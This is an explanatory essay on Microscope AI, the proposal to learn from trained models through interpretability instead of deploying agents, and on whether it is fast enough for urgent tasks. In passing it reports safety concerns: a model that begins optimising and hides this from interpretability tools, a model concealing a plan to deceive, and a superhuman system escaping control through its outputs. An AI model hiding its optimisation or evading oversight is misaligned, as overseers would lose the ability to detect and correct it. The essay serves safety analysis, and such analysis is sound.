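# Microscope AI and tasks that cannot wait for human understanding

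## Studying a model instead of deploying it, and where time enters

Microscope AI is a proposal for benefiting from a powerful machine-learning model without letting it act. Developers train a neural network to predict some body of data, researchers examine its internals to find out what it has learned, and people then use that knowledge themselves. The proposal depends on interpretability, the field that tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks. The alternative is to deploy an agent, an AI system that chooses and carries out actions itself.

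The idea reached AI safety researchers mainly through Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, which describes how Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, thought about the risks of artificial general intelligence. In the comments, Olah called the post a pretty accurate description and gave much of the credit to others. He said that Nick Cammarata had coined the term, and that Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had shaped the idea. Seven months later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) reduced the idea to two steps. Developers first train a predictive model on data they want to understand, and use interpretability tools to check that the model does not perform optimisation, which means searching for whatever would best achieve some goal. They then use the same tools to work out what the model learned about the data,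 and let that guide human decisions.

Olah liked to use Google Translate to explain how a microscope differs from more familiar designs. A user who puts in text gets a translation but learns nothing about either language. A microscope would be an interface onto all the linguistic knowledge that the translation network holds implicitly. Daniel Filan, in a later review under Hubinger's post, pointed out that strong go programs had changed how people play, but that players had learned from the programs' moves and win estimates. He knew of no new go knowledge that anyone had gained by looking inside the programs. In chess, Schut and colleagues have since extracted novel concepts from the game-playing network AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, counts this work as microscope AI. According to the survey, most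 scientists still cannot do such work because it takes expertise in machine learning, in interpretability and in the subject itself.

The motive for studying a model instead of deploying it is safety. An agent has to model the consequences of its actions, and a system that models the effect of its words on people may learn to manipulate them. Steven Byrnes, another commenter on the post, thought the important safety feature of a microscope was that it does no such modelling, which rules out manipulation and deceit. Olah, answering a different reader, said that agents trained by trial and reward raise a much wider range of accident concerns than models that learn only from data.

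Many of the other proposals in Hubinger's 2020 paper try to make sure that an advanced model optimises for what people want. Microscope AI aims for a model that does not optimise at all, and developers halt if their tools detect any optimisation. Hubinger saw two weak points. First, nobody knows whether a system can, even in principle, model the world without optimising, since a world model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent?" probably runs some kind of search to do so. Second, a model might start to optimise, and hide it, before the tools could detect it.

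How people would turn the insights into action is less clear. Hubinger's 2019 post says the insights inform action "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way". Much of the dispute over urgent tasks depends on the automated option. If a person must weigh each case, microscope AI can go no faster than people do, but if people may write what they learned from the model into a program and let it run, human speed limits only the studying. The two steps from 2020 mention only human decision-making, though Hubinger adds that microscope AI could give people the knowledge to build other systems safely.

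Neither text specifies how much a person must understand before the automation starts. A pipeline that passed a network's unexamined findings straight to a controller would fit the 2019 wording, but the network and controller together would amount to an agent. The safety argument holds for the automated route only if people understand the rule before it runs.

### Learning time and decision time

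In one medical example, the interpretability company Goodfire studied Pleiades, a model with seven billion parameters that can detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features people can inspect one at a time. They traced most of the diagnosis to nine features, all of which tracked the length of the DNA fragments. Nobody had systematically explored this signal in Alzheimer's disease, and the team had expected methylation, a chemical marking of the DNA, to matter most.

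They then stopped using the large model and fitted a simple statistical classifier to 11 measurements of fragment length, selected from 2,478 candidates. On an independent group of 25 people it scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.55 for a classifier built on methylation alone. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.78 is wide, from 0.56 to 0.95, because the group was so small.

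The researchers only had to study Pleiades once, and running the classifier on another blood sample takes them almost no time. Learning time is how long people need to understand a piece of knowledge from a model, and they spend it once per piece. Decision time is how long a person needs to judge one case and act, and they spend it on every case. If learning takes L hours and each decision takes D hours, a person who handles n cases spends L + nD hours. With L = 1,000, D = 1 and n = 10,000, learning averages six minutes per case, while each decision still takes an hour.

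Learning time includes more than the time spent studying the model, because a finding about a model may not be true of the world. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) makes this point with an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately but had not internalised Newton's mechanics, so nobody could have found a law of motion by studying them. Goodfire similarly concedes that fragment length may track either the disease or an artefact of how the data were produced, and that only experiments can show which.

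Fresh data can narrow that gap. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models of CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results, using a dataset of 41,628 patients. They found 397 concepts that predict later disease, with 4,463 significant links between a concept and a disease. At a second site, 74 per cent of the links replicated. At a third site, out of state, they tested only the links from scans and reports, and 55 per cent replicated. Finding so many links in one study suggests that the first part of learning time can shrink fast, but the rest may not. A link that replicates is still a correlation, and a doctor who wants to act on it needs to know what an intervention would change.

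Deadlines affect the two quantities differently. A task's time budget runs from when a response becomes possible to when it is too late. If a person makes the decision, the decision time has to fit within that budget. Hubinger treated human involvement mostly as a matter of cost. Keeping a person in the loop is cheap for a few large decisions, such as a chief executive's, and too expensive for masses of small ones. Time budgets are a separate constraint. Paying more people would be enough to handle a million small decisions that can each wait a week, but it would not let anyone make a considered judgement in two seconds.

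Nuclear regulators have turned this constraint into a working rule. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), tells inspectors to look for automatic protection against fast-acting faults, typically those that allow less than 30 minutes to respond. For slower faults, the plant may rely on its operators. The company that runs it must then separately establish the time available, from engineering models of the fault, and the time required, from task analysis, simulation or observation of staff. ONR counts from when the operator becomes aware of the problem, whereas the association of Western European regulators counts from the event that caused it.

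Cooling that starts by itself is a prepared response, meaning a rule, program or protection that people work out and understand in the years before an emergency and that then runs without a human decision. This works only if somebody foresaw the emergency. ONR's 30-minute expectation covers the faults that a plant's designers planned for, but not severe accidents, where the safety analysis may rely on operators acting early.

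### Two reasons a task can wait

Some tasks can wait for human understanding because another step is slower. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives the example of drug discovery, where clinical trials would still take years even if an AI system designed the perfect drug candidate in seconds. A month spent studying the model would add little to that time, and would add no delay if it ran alongside the trials. Other tasks can wait because nothing is lost by delay, as with AlphaZero's chess concepts, which nobody needed by a particular date.

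The difference matters once circumstances change. If trials were faster, human understanding would become the slow step. A player can no longer take their time learning the chess concepts once an opponent in the next tournament has a faster way to learn them.

Amdahl's law puts numbers on the first reason. It comes from computer engineering, where Amdahl, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, argued in 1967 against putting too much hope in many processors working side by side. About 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs went on data housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. Even a special-purpose machine might only halve that share, so this overhead alone would cap the gain at five to seven times. Amdahl made the case in words and figures; the formula that carries his name came later. If a step that cannot be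 sped up takes a share h of the total time, and everything else becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

S stays below 1/h however large k grows. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and people spend 20 of them understanding what a model has found. If AI makes the other 80 days ten times faster, the project takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, a speed-up of about 3.6. With infinitely fast AI it would still take 20 days, a speed-up of 5. The law also supports the case for microscope AI. If a clinical trial takes 90 of the 100 days and human understanding takes only five, removing the people altogether saves five days.

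That is less reassuring as the other steps speed up. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) had respondents judge optimistic ceilings on acceleration of about 100-fold for thinking tasks, including interpreting results, and about 25-fold for physical tasks. At those ceilings, a project whose time is split evenly between thinking and physical work would finish 40 times faster. If people still did the interpretation at today's speed, and it took 5 per cent of the original project's time, the project would finish only about 13 times faster, and interpretation would take up two-thirds of the new total.

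Liang applies the same reasoning to human judgement in general. In Liang's model, a task consists of E decisions and takes human effort H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)E, where ν is the share of decisions too novel for the AI system to infer what its user wants, and the other terms are the effort per decision of checking, correcting and dividing up the work. In a simulation of 5,000 decisions, 30 per cent of them novel, a more capable agent that caught most of its own errors cut human effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but doubling the number of decisions still doubled the total effort.

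Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows from the assumptions. One of them, that each decision needs its own share of human intent, is directly relevant to microscope AI. When one high-level specification settles many lower-level decisions, people spend more time learning and less time deciding. Liang expects such cases to shrink the human share, perhaps by a large factor, but not to eliminate it.

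### Four questions for sorting urgent tasks

No published scheme sorts tasks by whether microscope AI is fast enough for them. The four questions below are a provisional way to do so, written for this comparison.

1. How long is the time budget? If it exceeds decision time, a person can decide, with the model's knowledge to draw on.
2. How much notice is there beforehand? Learning time has to fit into the notice, along with the time to build and test a prepared response. Engineers may have ten years to study a fault that leaves them ten seconds when it strikes.
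3. Does the situation resemble known ones? A prepared response fits the cases its makers had in mind, and perhaps some of their neighbours.
4. Does a rival gain from delay? Without a rival, a slow answer costs whatever the waiting costs. An attacker or competitor can use the interval to make the problem worse.

The Alzheimer's marker is easy in every respect except that a late diagnosis harms patients. A reactor fault has a very short time budget, but automatic protection works there because engineers know long in advance that such a fault could happen, have already analysed similar ones, and usually face no opponent. The hard tasks combine a short time budget with little notice, an unfamiliar situation and an adversary. These conditions also reinforce one another, since an adversary who knows the prepared response will look for a situation it does not fit.

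### Strategic sufficiency

Microscope AI is strategically sufficient if it lets an actor that only studies its models protect itself against actors that deploy agents. A method can be excellent for science and still be too slow to meet this standard. The standard is lower than commercial competitiveness, about which Olah and Hubinger both had doubts, because a laboratory could lose customers to agents and remain secure. It is higher than harmlessness. Hubinger calls the "do nothing" proposal unacceptable because an actor who does nothing causes no catastrophe but doesn't change what anyone else does.

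Hubinger's 2019 post suggests that studying models might be enough if interpretability tools were really good and the largest AI coalition were well ahead of the next. That coalition might then use only microscope AI for quite some time, perhaps long enough to learn how to make agents safe or to gain a decisive advantage. Even then, study may not be enough for urgent tasks, because a year's lead in research does not by itself allow more time for a task that must be done in two seconds.

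There are three views on whether studying models without deploying them can be enough. The first is that study alone loses wherever speed decides the outcome, because AI agents act while people are still working out what their models know. The second is that people can work this out in advance and run the result as ordinary software, at machine speed. The third is that fast AI systems should handle what cannot wait, while people use what they learn from studying models to direct and check those systems.

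## The view that study alone loses wherever speed decides

Most of the case that study alone is too slow comes from *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by Gwern, an independent writer on AI. Olah had this essay in mind when he proposed microscopes. Gwern was arguing against tool AI, an idea from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky described an agent as a system that calculates which action would score best on some measure and then carries it out. A tool makes the same calculation but shows the user a summary instead of acting, much as Google Maps shows a route for a person to drive.

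A microscope AI is more restricted than a tool AI, since nobody asks it for answers. If tools are too slow for a task because a person has to approve each answer, microscopes will hardly be faster, because a person has to work out each answer from what the microscope helped them learn.

### The person as the slowest step

In his economic argument, Gwern applies Amdahl's law to human oversight. In high-frequency trading, algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of the whole system, while a competitor who removes the overseer doesn't face that limit.

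Waiting for a person becomes a greater handicap as AI improves. If a model takes ten seconds to find an answer and a person takes another ten to approve it, removing the person doubles the speed. If a better model needs only a tenth of a second, removing the person makes the process about a hundred times faster. Gwern concludes that it may then be worth replacing the person with an AI that is worse in many other respects.

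A slower process might still be worth having if people improved its decisions, but Gwern doubts that they keep doing so as programs get better. His best example is advanced chess, in which human players team up with chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the moves to the program, and some who weren't grandmasters won by choosing well among its suggestions. Gwern says that from around 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the other side made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game. That role takes learning time but no decision time, although an agent then plays the game.

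Staff shortages can also weaken human control. Gwern describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and saw signs that the workload was leading them to approve decisions without properly checking them. He accepts that regulation, unusual cases and the fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue because customers want results. For example, an investor with a few microseconds to buy a share has no time to act on advice.

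A trading firm could use microscope AI and still avoid the factor-of-two ceiling if its staff studied a model of the market, wrote down a rule they understood and let the rule trade at machine speed. The firm would then be limited by how long its staff took to learn. If the market's patterns changed every four weeks and people needed three weeks to understand each change, the firm would trade on current knowledge for only one week in four. If they needed five weeks, the rule would always be out of date. An agent that learned while it traded could adapt much sooner. Gwern's example is therefore decisive where a person has to approve each action, but when a rule can run by itself, the outcome depends on how fast the rule goes out of date.

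### Agents as better learners

Gwern's other argument is a bigger problem for microscope AI, because it concerns the knowledge that microscope AI is meant to provide. He claims that agents will understand the world better than tools, since the skills that let a system choose actions also let it choose what to learn from.

Part of his evidence comes from active learning, in which a learner selects the examples it would learn most from. On one toy problem he cites, this reduces the number of examples needed to reach an error rate ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Ignoring constants, an error rate of one in a thousand would take about ten well-chosen examples instead of a thousand random ones.

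The go program AlphaGo reached the level of a professional player by training on human games. It then surpassed all human players by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that never occurred in the human games. Go networks that learn only from human games can also fail badly at a "ladder", a forced chase across the board. Good players do not play out a ladder that is bound to fail, so the training games don't show how to answer one. Gwern expects this to be a general weakness of learning from records of competent people, because they avoid the worst mistakes and the records therefore contain little about what happens after one.

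Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose not to act, in which case it does whatever a tool would do. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. He adds that agents are harder to build and can need much more computation to train. He thinks they still perform better in the long run, by a margin that probably grows with the difficulty of the task.

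Microscope AI can have much of this advantage too. Gwern counts many choices inside the computer as "actions", such as which part of an input a network concentrates on, how long it computes, and which examples it trains on next. Developers could use many of these methods to train a predictive model that never acts on the outside world. Self-play is harder to reconcile with microscope AI. Researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, which learned by playing itself, so people can study such a system without deploying it. But AlphaZero was trained to win, and Hubinger's version of the proposal requires a predictive model that does not optimise.

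Microscope AI can't reveal facts that can only be learned by acting in the real world. A model trained on last year's network traffic can't show how a defender would respond to a new kind of probe. People can run that experiment and add the result to the training data, but an agent can run many such rounds in the time people take to run one. The delay may matter little in science, where the experiment itself is often slow, but it matters far more against an opponent who is also running experiments.

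Prediction from fixed data has also worked better than one would expect from the essay's original argument. In a later note, Gwern writes that he was struck by how well GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. This supports microscope AI, since a model can evidently learn a great deal without acting. But it also weakens the safety case, because a model that can imitate an agent may contain the planning that developers want to keep out.

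### What the proposal's own supporters concede

Hubinger called performance "perhaps the biggest question mark" over microscope AI. The question was whether better human understanding, without agents, could do the jobs for which people want advanced AI. He thought microscope AI was unlikely to provide very fine motor control, and he ruled it out for making large numbers of small decisions. For those decisions he contrasted it with amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who can consult the model. An amplified model could make the decisions itself.

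Hubinger saw hope for microscope AI in jobs that consist of a few important decisions, where having a person in the loop may even be an advantage if others prefer to negotiate with a human. One of his examples was AI research, the field that matters most for staying ahead. People who study models could keep up there if the work really consists of a few large judgements. But if it is mostly thousands of small experiments, his own rule about numerous decisions counts against microscope AI. Hubinger also left open how much effort it would take to extract what a model has learned, which he expected to depend on the tools available.

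*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports that Olah mostly agreed with Gwern and considered microscopes unlikely to be competitive. He placed most of his hopes for interpretability in other uses, such as checking a model for faults before its release. But he disputed that anyone has to build agents. He thought agents looked like the default because many people thinking about advanced AI saw them as the shortest path, and that a change in machine-learning researchers' priorities could open another path. This argument concerns what the field could choose together, so it offers little help to a single developer whose rivals have chosen agents.

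Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) that microscope AI "goes against almost every economic incentive", citing Gwern. Developers have described similar incentives less often than their critics have. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories are trying to make their systems more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense.

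Segerie added an argument about discovery, which he called fuzzy. He divided the facts that people might hope to get from a microscope into three cases:

- If somebody has already written the fact down, a search engine will do.
- If the fact is not in the data at all, someone has to experiment or explore to find it, which takes an agent.
- If the fact lies hidden in the data, a model may learn it by prediction alone. But reading it off the model's internals has proved very hard, and a model able to learn deep truths in this passive way might already be dangerous.

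The third case looks better for microscope AI now than it did in 2023. Segerie relied on a study that had found only familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero. Researchers have since found new ones in AlphaZero, and Goodfire found its Alzheimer's marker in another model. Neither model needed to be dangerous for people to learn from it.

In the second case, Segerie assumes that the explorer has to be the AI. People in a laboratory can also explore, by testing what the model suggests and training it again on the results. Microscope AI can then make discoveries of this kind too, at the speed of human experiments. The economic objection still stands, but it has less independent support than the number of its adherents suggests, because Olah and Segerie both start from Gwern's essay.

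### The argument that someone must stop the others

None of this shows that an actor without agents is in danger. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), supplies an argument that would. *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a long list of reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can do, to kill everyone. Several of its early points form a chain:

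1. There is a time limit. Computer chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well. If every leading developer holds back, the limit moves but does not go away, unless progress in hardware and software stops worldwide.
2. A developer who builds only a weak, safe system does not remove the danger, because someone else will build a stronger one. A sponge is perfectly safe too, Yudkowsky remarks, and it stops nobody.
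3. While few actors have such AI, one of them must therefore use it for a "pivotal act", a single large step that prevents everyone else from building a system that destroys the world. His example is to burn all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He does not recommend this, and uses it to indicate how much power the step would take.
4. No system that is safe because it is weak can perform such an act. If people could do it with the abilities they have, they could do it today. They cannot, since they face opponents of about their own strength who do not want to be stopped. They would need a system that can work out things they are nowhere near working out themselves.
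5. Such a system is capable of killing everyone, and only its design keeps it from doing so. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear core that melts down unless engineers actively maintain it.

Applied to microscope AI, the argument is that a careful developer may study its models in perfect safety while a less careful one builds a system that kills them both. If the premises hold, an actor can protect itself only by protecting everybody, which is much harder than surviving a rival's attacks.

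The deadlines in the chain run from about six months to three years, so people would have to learn and then act on what they learned within that time, not decide within seconds. That might be feasible for a discovery about chips or materials, but it becomes harder if the rival is itself a fast AI. *The Problem*, a later statement by MIRI, predicts that AI smarter than people will drastically outperform them on speed. It also points out that engineers can quickly redesign AI systems already in use. After people spend six months learning how a rival's system works, it may already have been redesigned.

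The fourth premise does not obviously cover microscope AI. Yudkowsky rejects systems that are safe because they are weak, but the model being studied could be very strong and safe because it never acts. The premise would exclude it only if people could not learn from a strong model how to do something they cannot do now. Yudkowsky also gives a reason to doubt that the model would be safe. He thinks a system much smarter than people could probably escape their control even if they only looked at its outputs. Someone using a microscope looks at internal features instead of answers, which makes manipulation harder, but the model's knowledge still has to reach people's minds.

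The third premise has drawn the most direct opposition. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher (one who works on making AI systems pursue what people intend), calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks safe AI can reduce the danger in many smaller ways. It can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unsafe systems are, and use up the "free energy", the easy opportunities that an unsafe system would otherwise exploit to grow. He expects AI to become very useful for such work before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He also warns that governments would see a laboratory strong enough to impose a pivotal act on the world as an existential threat and respond accordingly.

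Christiano agrees that powerful AI may well disempower humanity, and that persuading everyone not to build it is a difficult political problem. But his alternatives leave more room for microscope AI. People can do research and demonstrate danger with knowledge drawn from models they never deploy. An interpretability team would have a strong demonstration if it could show a plan to deceive inside a rival's model. Microscope AI is less suited to using up easy opportunities, because somebody has to take them before an AI does. People can close an unpatched software flaw with a patch they understand, but they probably need systems that act to make money in fast-moving markets.

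Whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right depends mainly on how suddenly dangerous abilities arrive. A sudden jump would lead to one decisive contest, with little time to learn from earlier ones, whereas gradual improvement would give defenders a series of weaker systems to study and prepare for. Neither text includes measurements that would show who is right.

### How much richer agents might make an economy

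The economic half of the case does have numbers. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, compared two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only ever assists people. In "Agent World", it can do their jobs and their research by itself, and from some point between 2026 and 2030 it can start to multiply. Both begin with the same population, capital and technology. In simplified notation, their outputs are:

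Tool World: Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1 − α)

Agent World: Y = K^α × (A × (L + ωN))^(1 − α)

Here K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers and α, set at 0.35, is capital's weight in production. N is the number of AI agents at work, each doing as much as ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. The number of agents grows with spending on computers, while the number of people grows by less than 1 per cent a year.

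The two worlds differ most in research, which is how technology improves. In Tool World, an AI assistant raises a human researcher's output by 10 to 90 per cent, so even the best tools cannot double it. In Agent World, each AI researcher is worth at least one human researcher, and the number of AI researchers is not limited in this way.

Sytsma ran the comparison 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. By 2045 its GDP was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, but a few extreme runs pull that average up, some of them ending with economies several orders of magnitude larger. At the median growth rates of 4.6 per cent a year with agents and 2.0 per cent with tools, the ratio after 20 years would be only about 1.65.

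Tool World came out ahead in roughly 2 per cent of runs, by about a tenth of a percentage point a year. This happened when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. The result depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing power could support. Sytsma had no direct evidence for this number and tried values a thousandfold apart. Other forecasts also vary widely. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) reports that published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over a decade run from 0.1 to 30 per cent.

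Sytsma acknowledges that the direction of the result is unsurprising, since Tool World has a human bottleneck by definition and Agent World removes it. The exercise therefore estimates how much difference the bottleneck would make if people were the bottleneck, but it cannot test whether they are. Agent World also assumes that its agents are aligned and do no large-scale harm. Yudkowsky doubts this assumption, and microscope AI is meant to avoid needing it.

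Sytsma calculated that the unmodelled benefits of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's current GDP to make up for its lower output through 2045. The figure depends on how much a planner dislikes risk. Sytsma considers the lower figure a modest bar if the alternative carries a risk of human extinction. A company weighing its own prospects may judge differently. By another of the report's estimates, making agents able to multiply one year sooner is worth about 60 per cent of annual GDP, and whoever does so first could hope to collect part of that value.

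Microscope AI does not correspond to either world. The tools in Tool World draft code and clean data alongside researchers all day, while a microscope contributes only what people have extracted from it and understood, so in that respect it should do worse than Tool World. But people can also turn what they learn into ordinary software that does a job without them, as Goodfire's small classifier could in principle do for blood samples, and Tool World has no separate term for software that replaces workers. It is unknown how these two effects would balance, so the gap of 3.8 points should not be read as the loss from relying on microscopes.

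### Earning less and being unable to defend oneself

People often confuse the claim that actors who decline to use agents will earn less with the claim that those actors cannot protect themselves from others who use agents. Gwern's argument about competition, the concessions by Hubinger and Olah, and the RAND model mainly concern the first claim. Together they make it likely, at least if agents can be made reliable.

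The second claim needs further premises. Sytsma's model contains a single economy with no rivals, trade or war, so nothing in it can attack anything else. An actor can be poorer than its neighbours and still secure if defence takes few resources compared with attack, or if it can prepare its defences in advance. Greater wealth can also leave an actor exposed if its agents turn on it or an enemy takes control of them.

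Lower income could make an actor less secure over time, because a rival whose economy is 1.65 times as large after two decades can buy more computers and weapons and hire more skilled people. That takes years, so the actor has time to notice, form alliances or change course. A fast attack leaves no time for this, and having a working defence already in place then matters more than the size of the economy.

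## The view that understanding can be prepared in advance and run as software

The main reply to Gwern is that nobody has to think quickly during an attack if the defence is already in place. Once people have written what they learned from a model as a program, it runs as fast as the hardware allows, and only the learning time remains. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases at an hour each, a program would save all 10,000 hours of deciding, though it would take time to write and test. After that, the number of cases and how fast they arrive would hardly matter.

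The physicist Max Tegmark, in a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, illustrates the idea with a rocket. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new algorithm for flying to the space station, people would ask him to write it as code and then verify the code themselves, rather than put him on board to steer. Tegmark wants people to treat powerful neural networks the same way, using them to discover algorithms but never putting them in control.

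The rocket is a favourable example. Steering one requires corrections faster than a person could consider them, but engineers have years to prepare, they know the physics, and on a trip to a space station nobody is trying to make them fail. Tegmark also says that controllable AI can deliver much of what people want "if you just take your time", but the urgent tasks don't allow that.

The reply extends to AI itself if, as Hubinger remarks, microscope AI could give people the knowledge to build other systems safely. He compares it with STEM AI, a proposal to confine a model to scientific and technical problems so that it never has to model people. Of the 11 proposals, he writes, only STEM AI could not be used for alignment work, because that work requires thinking about humans. People might therefore use microscope AI to prepare a fast agent whose design they understand. This is a much larger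 hope than preparing a steering program, and it is harder to test.

### From a trained network to code that runs without it

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, set out the full method. It depends on formal verification, which means producing a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification. The route from network to running software has five steps:

1. Developers train a neural network until it does some task well.
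2. They extract the algorithm that the network learned.
3. They write the algorithm as ordinary code, and people write a specification of what the code must and must not do.
4. An AI system or a person finds a proof that the code meets the specification, and a simple program checks the proof.
5. The code runs, and the network does not.

The first step uses a network because training a network is much easier than finding a program. Training adjusts millions of numbers a little at a time, using mathematics to work out which way to move each one. A search through all possible Python programs has no such guide, since changing one character can make a working program useless. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks have this advantage only during training. A trained network is just one way to carry out a computation, so they expect that verified software doing the same thing could replace it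 without losing performance.

The fourth step is practical because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker for Metamath, a widely used proof system, takes only 300 lines of Python. People can trust the result without trusting whoever found it. Splitting a proof into parts also makes the search much shorter. In the simplest case, two searches for proofs of length n take 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ steps, while a single search for a proof of twice that length takes 2²ⁿ. With n = 20, that is about two million steps compared with a trillion.

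Tegmark and Omohundro would apply this well beyond steering programs. They want hardware that won't run any program or carry out any dangerous action without a valid proof of safety. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would automatically block an order for a deadly virus, even with nobody on duty. The response would be prepared entirely in advance, but it would require a global hardware standard to work.

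They also argue that safety properties must be proved. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every model of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so they infer that a safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a sufficiently powerful adversary may find out how. This inference ignores how hard violations and proofs can be to find. A violation may be as hard to find as a long random password, and a proof may be too long for anyone to find. The reply to Gwern does not need so strong a claim, because a prepared response only has to work well enough in time.

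There are two ways to get the code in the third step. A language model can write it directly. Interpretability tools, or a second AI system with full access to the network, can also extract the algorithm from the network's internals. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that the first way may come too late, because it may require roughly human-level intelligence. Humans are the only species that can turn much of their own intuitive skill into written instructions. The second way does not require a model to explain itself. Only the second way is strictly microscope AI, because a language model that writes and debugs programs is a deployed system.

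### MIPS: a small case from start to finish

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, with Tegmark among them, automated the second way for very small networks. They called their method MIPS, for program synthesis based on mechanistic interpretability. It starts from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry along a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as memory. At each step i the network computes

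hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

where x is the input, h the hidden state and y the output, and f and g are small networks themselves. MIPS then proceeds in four stages.

1. It looks for the smallest network that does the task with perfect accuracy on test data.
2. It simplifies the network's weights without changing the outputs. Many sets of weights give the same behaviour, and training usually ends at a messy one.
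3. It collects the hidden states that occur in use. On the tasks that suit the method they fall into tight clusters, so the network amounts to a finite-state machine, a device with a limited number of states and a table that determines the next one. MIPS labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the tables, and puts them into a template for a Python program.

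In binary addition, for example, 10,000 hidden states formed just four clusters, enough to represent two bits, one for the digit to output and one for the carry. The resulting program uses the method children learn at school, which nobody had given the network. It reads the next digits c and d of the two numbers, starting from the right, and updates both bits. The new output is 1 if an odd number of c, d and the old carry are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. To add 3 (binary 11) and 1 (binary 01), the program first adds 1 and 1, outputs 0 and carries 1. It then adds 1, 0 and the carry, and again outputs 0 and carries 1. Finally it outputs the carry, which gives 100, or 4.

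MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 such tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model at the time, solved 30 when it had to guess the rule from examples, and it missed 13 of the 32 that MIPS solved. The comparison was not meant to rank the two. GPT-4 Turbo saw only one pair of lists per prompt and had three attempts, while the networks trained on large numbers of examples. The researchers had kept only tasks that a network learned perfectly, so MIPS failed to extract about half of the available algorithms, which matters more for microscope AI than the comparison with GPT-4 Turbo.

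MIPS sometimes failed on tasks similar to ones it solved. It handled addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and it could keep a running total modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. Michaud and colleagues identified two main causes. Noise sometimes put a few wrong entries into a table, so no simple formula fitted it. In other cases, a network stored information in a continuous quantity, so its states did not form clusters. The researchers thought many failures were near misses that better training or clustering could fix.

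A correct program can also be hard to read. When the task was to add the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without its simplifying stage produced a program full of constants such as 483 and 190, which few readers would recognise as a sum. With simplification, it produced a program in which five variables pass the numbers along and the last line adds them. Several of the finished programs still resemble the cluttered version. The safety case for microscope AI depends on people understanding the program as well as on extracting it.

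The team also took the adder through the fourth step. They translated it into Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and added the necessary assertions by hand. Dafny then verified that the program matches ordinary addition for all pairs of ten-bit numbers. There are only about a million such pairs, so a computer could have tested every one. The exercise matters because it covers the whole path from a trained network to verified code, though only for a skill people already had.

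### Readable rules from larger systems

Since then, people have extracted knowledge from much larger networks, though mostly by hand and one finding at a time. Goodfire's Alzheimer's classifier, which runs without the large model, comes closest to the full method. But the researchers did not recover everything the model does, and nobody can prove the classifier correct, because "has Alzheimer's disease" has no formal definition.

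Another line of work copies what a network does without looking inside it. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama trained decision trees, which are nested yes-or-no questions, to imitate neural networks that controlled simple games and simulations. For a toy version of the video game Pong, they proved that the tree never loses. Such a tree reacts instantly, and people can inspect it. This copying, called policy distillation, resembles microscope AI because the original network only has to act in a simulator.

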